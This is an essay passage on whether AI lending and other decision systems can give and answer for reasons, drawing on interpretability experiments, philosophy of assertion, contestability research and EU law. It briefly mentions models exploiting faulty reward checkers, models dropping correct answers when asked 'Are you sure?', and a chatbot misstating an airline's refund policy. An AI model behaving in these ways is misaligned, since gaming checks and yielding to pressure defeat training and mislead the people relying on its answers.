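Suppose the sample has four borrowers. The neuron's activations are 2 and 1 for the two who defaulted, and 0 and −1 for the two who repaid. The first sum is e² + e = 10.1 and the second is 11.5, so the probability of default rises from 50% to 88%. The odds rise from 1 to 7.4, and the strength is ½ ln 7.4 = 1. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their activations in each case and apply the same formulas. One neuron can be a reason for several propositions at once.

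They tested whether changing these neurons changes the output. In a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found the five neurons that counted most towards classifying a film review as positive and the five that counted most against it. The model had classified 91.2% of reviews correctly. When they reversed and enlarged the activations of the first five and set the others to their averages, 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers became "negative". The corresponding change turned 98.6% of its correct "negative" answers into "positive". In a network that recognises handwritten digits, similar changes to 20 neurons almost always stopped it from recognising a given digit. Making it report a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

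The researchers also trained a network to recognize digits with stronger reasons for its correct answers. It was as accurate as an ordinary network on normal images, with both above 99%, but did better on images altered to fool it. At one level of alteration it was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network, and at a higher level 44.6%, compared with 27.1%.

For the positive reviews, Hornischer and Leitgeb set each of the five neurons to its average activation minus five times its current activation. Interventions this drastic show that the neurons can control the answer, but are weaker evidence of how much they contribute at ordinary activation levels.

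A high strength also does not by itself make something a good reason, because the formula measures only association in a sample that someone chose. A neuron that responds to the applicant's postcode would have a strength of 1 if its activations matched past defaults as in the example.

### Concepts and standards of evidence

A learner can build new concepts while still relying on standards of evidence set by someone else. Drescher's program created an item to represent an unseen object, but it judged whether a schema was reliable using a test that Drescher wrote, which it never revised. The Othello network learned to represent the board, but its training defined success as predicting the next move in the transcript.

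Research on students suggests that people, too, can do one kind of learning without the other. Chatzikyriakidou and colleagues describe a 1998 survey of about 1,500 physics students at three universities. Over the first semester, the students' views of what it takes to know physics moved away from those of experts. Later studies found the same in large lecture courses, even where students' grasp of the concepts measurably improved. Courses that dealt explicitly with how people know things in physics often reversed the trend. The surveys record what students say about learning, which may differ from how they judge evidence in practice.

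For lending, the second kind of learning matters more to justification. A network could construct a useful concept of seasonal income from repayment records. It would need another ability to notice that the records omit everyone the bank refused, or that past officers entered some incomes carelessly, and to trust the records less as a result. King and Kitchener's late-stage thinkers do this when they ask both what the evidence supports and whether it is good.

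### Fluent answers and tested beliefs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models do neither kind of constructing. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token is a point, the model picks the next point according to probabilities learned from text, and a conclusion is where the walk stops. They argue that this process separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones.

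Quattrociocchi and colleagues then compare human and machine judgement at seven points. In their account, models start from text rather than perception and social life, split it into tokens rather than interpreting whole situations, and rely on statistical associations rather than experience. They follow correlations, while people reason about causes. People also monitor their own uncertainty, whereas models cannot suspend judgement. Finally, models lack the goals that people have and have no stake in the outcome. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and a person gets an answer without the work of forming a justified belief. They argue that this is harmful even when the answer is correct.

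The last point is persuasive, but it concerns how the reader uses the text. A loan officer who accepts a fluent refusal without checking anything has not formed a justified belief about the applicant, even if she would have defaulted. The same would be true if he accepted a colleague's excellent report without reading it critically.

The argument about the models themselves is weaker. The graph describes the output correctly, but the probabilities at each step depend on the network's activations. In the Othello network, those activations include the state of the board, so the output can be a walk on the graph even though every step depends on the board. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing more than predict tokens. The claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" also goes too far, since Kumaran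 and colleagues changed how often models abstained by altering their internal confidence signals.

None of this establishes that the models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like state: it should usually be accurate, be logically consistent, take the same form across subjects, and guide what the model does. Researchers using existing methods have not found states that clearly meet all four. Some probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they probably detected something other than truth.

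*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that models' outputs are not knowledge, partly because they lack resistance to revision. Models that abandon correct answers when someone asks "Are you sure?" fit this description. The paper proposes that models generate hypotheses and people exercise reflective control.

A stronger reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues comes from a kind of training in which models do meet failure. Developers of reasoning models use problems whose answers a program can check:

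1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the answer with a known one, running code against tests or submitting a formal proof to a proof checker. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one 0.
3. The training makes attempts that scored above the average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on (reward − average reward) / standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. An attempt that reaches the wrong answer therefore becomes less likely, however plausible it seems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method raised a model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6%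 to 71.0%, without any worked examples to imitate.

This resembles Piaget's account in that something other than the learner's expectations decides whether an attempt has worked. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a related method, training on human ratings, only adjusts statistical tendencies and creates no commitment to values, and they could say the same here. But human learning also adjusts physical tendencies in the brain, so adjusting tendencies does not by itself rule out forming a belief. Mollo and Millière, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that internal states can come to represent the world if training selects them for producing factually accurate answers.

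The reply has limits too. The reward usually depends on the final answer, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models performed better after training on reasoning that was invalid or meaningless. The developers also supply the checker, so the model learns to meet a standard of evidence it did not construct, and it may learn to exploit a faulty checker. Once training ends, the model's weights no longer change in response to failure. An agent can still test its answer by running its code, reading the error and trying again, but it may keep nothing for the next task.

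A bank cannot quickly check its model's lending decisions, because repayment takes years and refused applicants get no loan to repay. It could find out whether refused applicants would repay by making small loans to a random few, at some risk to itself and to those who struggle to pay. If borrowers like our applicant repaid, a model trained on the results would have to change which applicants it classes as bad risks. The model would have constructed its standard of evidence as well only if it had recognised that the old records could not answer the question and had proposed the experiment itself.

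## Who answers for the reasons given

Even if a model had worked out its own standards of evidence, the applicant would still need someone to defend the refusal if she disputed it. One tradition in philosophy treats this duty as part of giving a reason. In 1956, Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we place their state of mind in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than just describing it. On this view, reliability is not enough for knowledge. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red may always be right, but it doesn't know that the thing is red, because it can't defend what it said.

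Robert Brandom built an account of assertion on this idea. Sambrotta (2026) explains in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that Brandom thinks what people say has meaning because they treat one another as having commitments and entitlements. A speaker who asserts something commits to defending it, and is entitled to it only if there is a good enough defence. Listeners keep track of both, much as players keep score in a game.

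Suppose a loan officer tells the applicant that she could not repay the loan. The table follows the score through the conversation.

| Step | What happens | Where this leaves the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | He says she could not repay the loan | He has a commitment to this claim and to what follows from it, such as that she could not repay a larger loan on the same terms |
| Challenge | She asks how he knows | He must show that he has an entitlement to the claim |
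| Defence | He replies that she earns £1,500 a month and pays £900 of it towards her debts | He has two more commitments, which she may also challenge |
| Counter-evidence | She produces payslips for £2,400 a month | He loses his entitlement to the income figure unless he can discredit the payslips |
| Withdrawal | He takes back the income figure | He must also take back his original claim, unless he has another good reason for it |

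Doyle's truth maintenance system would make similar changes by relabelling statements. Brandom's account adds other people, who can hold a speaker to what he said. If the officer ignored the payslips, he would still have lost his entitlement to the claim, and the applicant could complain. A colleague who had repeated the claim on his word would lose the entitlement too. The applicant is also committed to withdrawing her challenge if the payslips turn out to be forged.

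### Can a language model make a commitment?

The bank could give the officer's job to a language model, which might produce all the same sentences. Philosophers who use Brandom's account disagree about whether the model would be making and withdrawing commitments. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not disqualify them. On this view, a system qualifies if it can play the game of giving reasons and asking others for theirs. The point about complexity is persuasive, since nobody can follow what happens in a loan officer's brain either. But it answers only one objection and does not show that any current system can play the game.

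Sambrotta thinks that current language models cannot justify their decisions, because acting in line with a rule is different from following it. Children learn to speak among people who correct them and expect them to answer for what they say, whereas models learn which words tend to follow which. Even training on human feedback only adjusts those tendencies. Sambrotta therefore calls their outputs simulations of assertion. A model may offer a reason, respond to a challenge and retract a claim without committing itself to anything.

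Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Keshet argues that only something capable of commitment can be morally responsible. Commitment, in this account, requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to regard its actions as its own, and Keshet argues that language models have neither. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but not made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output.

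The argument in the title is sound but settles little. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%, and picks between them at random. It would approve about three in ten identical applications, and the random draw would not make either answer a choice. But the bank could remove the randomness by always taking the more probable answer, and the model would be no closer to making a commitment. The case against models therefore has to rest on meaning and ownership. Keshet supports it partly by describing training as predicting human text, during which the model never samples its own output. This omits the later stage in which reasoning models learn from their own attempts at problems. That stage does not prove that the outputs mean anything to the model, but it weakens the inference from how models are trained.

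*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) shifts the dispute from what models can do to the social position they hold. It argues that a speaker can make a commitment only from a position among people who assess one another, where others can challenge and penalise the speaker and the speaker bears the consequences. No test of behaviour could establish that a model has such a position, so a more capable model would be no closer to having one. When a person talks to a language model, only the person has this position. An impressive conversation could therefore satisfy Marchettoni's test of whether a system can play the game and still be irrelevant to Fenoglio's question of whether the system has a place in it.

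The example of companies suggests that an entity can hold a position that carries consequences without being conscious. A bank has no mind apart from those of its staff, but it can sign a contract, retract a statement and pay damages. A language model usually has no assets to lose, and may keep no memory of what it told an applicant last week. Fenoglio leaves open the possibility that future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

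### Weak responsiveness to reasons

Some philosophers set an easier standard. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) says that current models arguably already have weak responsiveness to reasons, a term from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent has this if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. Sekatskaya points out that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict, as they do for someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles how much to say, so a model that handles such requests well must be keeping track of what people want and why.

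The bank's model could easily meet this standard. Suppose it would approve the applicant if she won the lottery, but would ignore payslips, a guarantor and proof that she had cleared her debts. It would respond to one sufficient reason, but arguing with it would be useless. Fischer and Ravizza themselves thought weak responsiveness was not enough for moral responsibility, and required an agent to recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern. Sekatskaya's examples make it plausible that models do more than the minimum, but models that change their answers when someone asks "Are you sure?" are responding to pressure as well as to reasons.

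Responding to a reason is also different from withdrawing an earlier claim. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined this in one short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and challenged it twice, first by restating the issue in morally loaded terms and then by stipulating a research finding that contradicted one of the model's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly accept that it had withdrawn anything. Muhammad concludes only that such explanations are tools in the space of reasons and not yet unambiguous participants. One answer, interpreted by one person, cannot show how often models do this, and people also change their position without admitting it.

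The distinction would matter to the applicant. If the model first writes that her income is too low and then, when given her payslips, writes that her debts are too high, it has changed its reason without retracting the old one. The false income figure may stay in her file, and she cannot tell whether the new reason contributed to the original refusal.

### Speaking for the bank

If the model makes no commitments, someone else might make them through it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, as when a spokesperson's statement commits the company. Sambrotta rejects this account of chatbots because ordinary conversations with them have no clearly identifiable person or body responsible for the content. But when a letter refuses a loan, the bank is clearly responsible for the content. It chose the model, sent the letter under its own name, and will keep the money or lend it elsewhere.

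In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's actual policy did not allow this. It refused to pay and suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything.

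This settles who has to answer the applicant, but not whether the answer is any good. The bank may have to defend the refusal without knowing why its model refused her.

### Defending a decision nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues argue that a machine learning system can justify its decisions. In their view, people can trust a reliable model without understanding it, as long as good normative reasons support what it does. They compare this with an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact and asks whether his stated reasons are sound. She does not investigate whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. The trial judge himself may not know what led him to his decision.

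Their second example is a queue for kidney transplants. A program that nobody can interpret has ranked a patient called Tom 57th, and he asks why. Babic and colleagues would answer him with moral arguments about how much he needs a kidney, how likely the operation is to succeed and how many healthy years he could expect compared with other patients. They might add that race should never count, whatever the consequences.

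Babic and colleagues then imagine that the queue contains 50 Black patients in their twenties, in good health, and 50 White patients in their fifties, in poor health. The White patients have the first 50 places, and Tom is Black. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this result. They consider one possible defence, that someone set the order by tossing coins, a neutral procedure. They do not decide whether justification should depend on the procedure, the outcome or both. But the defence is barely credible, because a random order would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

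The example supports part of their argument. An outcome can be so bad that nobody needs to look inside the program to condemn it. Defending an outcome is harder, because good reasons may support several different decisions. Suppose there are good medical arguments for putting Tom anywhere from 50th to 60th. Even if the program would have put a White patient with the same medical record 50th, its designers could give good reasons for putting Tom 57th. Those reasons would not show that the program ignored race. To show that, the designers would have to find out what influenced its decision.

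Babic and colleagues give a similar example, an otherwise fair and transparent program that reduces patients' chances if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a program can destroy trust in it. The example also shows why good reasons for the outcome are not enough, since someone who did not know about the rule would keep trusting an untrustworthy program.

The comparison with appeals has the same weakness. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, however well written the judge's opinion was. They call this an extreme exception, but it would be odd to care about the real basis of a ruling only when it involved money. Also, the trial judge gave his reasons when he ruled, whereas the bank would be composing reasons for a program's decision that came without any.

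American law is also stricter with agencies than with judges. In 1943, the Supreme Court noted that an appeal court should uphold a correct result even if the judge below gave a wrong reason. It refused to extend this to a decision that called for an agency's judgement, because the court would then be making a judgement that the law had left to the agency. A bank's decision about whom to lend to is more like the agency's decision than a ruling on a point of law, since the bank has to judge how much risk to take.

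Normative reasons alone can therefore justify the outcome, and perhaps the bank's decision to stand by it, but they do not show that the program's decision was based on them. Babic and colleagues could reply that they also allow for examining the process. That would go much of the way towards showing what the decision was based on, and nobody would need to understand the program's internal workings. The bank could change the applicant's postcode and run the program again, as in the other tests of basing. But it would then be relying on facts about what produced the decision, as well as on good reasons.

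A loan officer can also refuse an applicant for his own reasons, whatever the model responded to. He does this if he reads the file, judges that her income and debts are good grounds for refusal, and would have approved her otherwise. The bank could check whether its officers work like this by giving them files that the model has wrongly refused. An officer who overturns 18 out of 20 refusals is exercising judgement, but if he overturns only two, he is mostly signing the model's decisions.

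### Institutions that vouch for a model

An officer or doctor who relies on a model needs some reason to do so. Babic and colleagues observe that people trust paracetamol, although scientists do not fully understand how it works, because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose something similar for medical AI, an "institutional explanation" that gives doctors reasons to rely on a system in their own practice. To provide one, the institutions that design and use the system must be open about its built-in assumptions, how they measured its accuracy, and how they audit it for bias and failures. They must also work with experts and users on how it will function in the field.

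Theunissen and Browning argue that accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations mean little to a doctor without an institutional explanation of how the system was tested and monitored. A doctor who learns that a system is 95% accurate does not know whether the test included patients like hers, or whether anyone has checked the system since the hospital bought new scanners. An institutional explanation could cover both. It justifies her reliance on the system, but does not give the patient a reason for this particular diagnosis.

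Smart and colleagues think that decisions with moral consequences require more than reasons to rely on a system. People must be able to challenge such a decision, and whoever made it must be able to show how it respects the moral limits of the setting. A model cannot meet these requirements by itself. It may correctly predict how many of 10,000 prisoners the police will arrest again, but it cannot explain why a particular prisoner would be one of them. Smart and colleagues therefore want a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model's outputs, which its designers should test as carefully as the model.

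The last condition matters because a wrapper may exist only on paper. An officer who has two minutes per file and cannot overrule the model gives the applicant someone to blame but no real review. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Babic and colleagues would blame the people responsible for an unjustified decision, and in this case those people should include the managers who designed the procedure.

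### What a challenge needs

A right to complain is of little use to someone who does not know what to complain about. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Under their definition, the information must be enough to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to overturn the decision. They also stress that the decision-maker and the person affected have different interests. When a bank advises a rejected applicant on how to qualify next time, both may want her to succeed, but if she claims that the bank made a mistake, it may prefer her not to find the evidence.

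A statement of what would have changed the decision can be such evidence if it involves something the bank should not consider. But the bank may have to test many combinations of features. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss the discrimination. With ten such features, each with a single alternative, there are 1,023 combinations of changes. An employer that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, so Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model.

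Even the right answer may need evidence from outside the model. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his illness had caused the result and was irrelevant to the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this.

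*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* looks for evidence that, by the decision-maker's own standards, should overturn a decision. It argues that the usual explanations rarely provide such evidence. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and LIME indicates that asking for a larger one would have improved her chances. This is probably an error, but it may affect only other applicants with similar files, and her own refusal could still be correct. The paper proposes three better kinds of evidence.

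The first is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from, so the bank could have got a different program that was just as accurate. Suppose it trains 100 such programs, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 40 programs are wrong about her, so one picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This is a strong argument for reviewing the refusal but a weaker one for reversing it, because most of the programs would still refuse her.

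The second is incorrect data. If the applicant proves that the bank recorded her income wrongly, and its program would approve her with the correct figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its program. If her correct income is comfortable, Program A would approve her, but Program B would still refuse her. She therefore needs to see the data the bank used and try the corrected figure in the program.

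The third is evidence that the program never considered, such as proof that her debts came from medical treatment that has ended. The paper proves that an ideal predictor with more information makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. But the bank's program can't use the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters. That person would also have to take into account that applicants are unlikely to send in evidence against themselves.

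All three kinds of evidence show whether the bank meets its own standards. An applicant who thinks the bank sets its threshold too low, or should not use postcodes, needs a moral or legal argument instead.

### What the record has to preserve

To use any of this evidence, the applicant needs a record of what the bank decided and why. Brandes considers such a record sufficient if it is true and serves four uses for someone who can consult nothing else except the material it refers to. The table applies these four uses to the refusal.

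| Use | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision | The lending rule, the figures for income and debt, and who or what applied the rule |
| Limit what it means | A note that the bank refused this amount on March's figures and did not find her dishonest |
| Work it out again | The version of the program and its threshold, or a statement that an officer used judgement |
| Challenge it | Whom to contact, by when, and what evidence they will consider |

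Software can check only part of this. Brandes introduced a single defect into each of 164 copies of three invented records and ran the copies through a program that checks a record's format. The program rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose rule, limits and route of challenge were empty. A person has to judge whether the entries are specific enough to use, and only evidence from outside the record can show that they are true. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some said colleagues had adjusted or falsified records.

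Real records can also lack detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to send those reasons to a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule the platform cited. The sample is small, a language model did the coding, and only Brandes checked it.

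The record should also be made at the time of the decision, because a reader cannot distinguish a later record from a rationalisation. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, which may elaborate on their original reasons but not add new ones. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that people would otherwise have to chase a moving target. Under this rule, a bank that cited the applicant's debts could later explain that concern in more detail. If it had cited her income instead, and she disproved what it said, it could not then switch to her debts.

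### What EU law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can generally obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of the agency's automated assessment.

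The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a company cannot offer an attractive argument that had nothing to do with the decision. The ruling therefore requires a faithful explanation, whereas Babic and colleagues think people really need a right to a justification.

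Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers many systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a new law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 may formally apply already because it is in a separate chapter on enforcement, but it depends on the postponed rules to define a high-risk system, so an applicant refused credit this autumn would be unwise to rely on it alone.

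The revised consumer credit directive, which member states are due to apply from 20 November 2026, may help her sooner. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the directive lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. She could then show her payslips to someone with the power to change the result.
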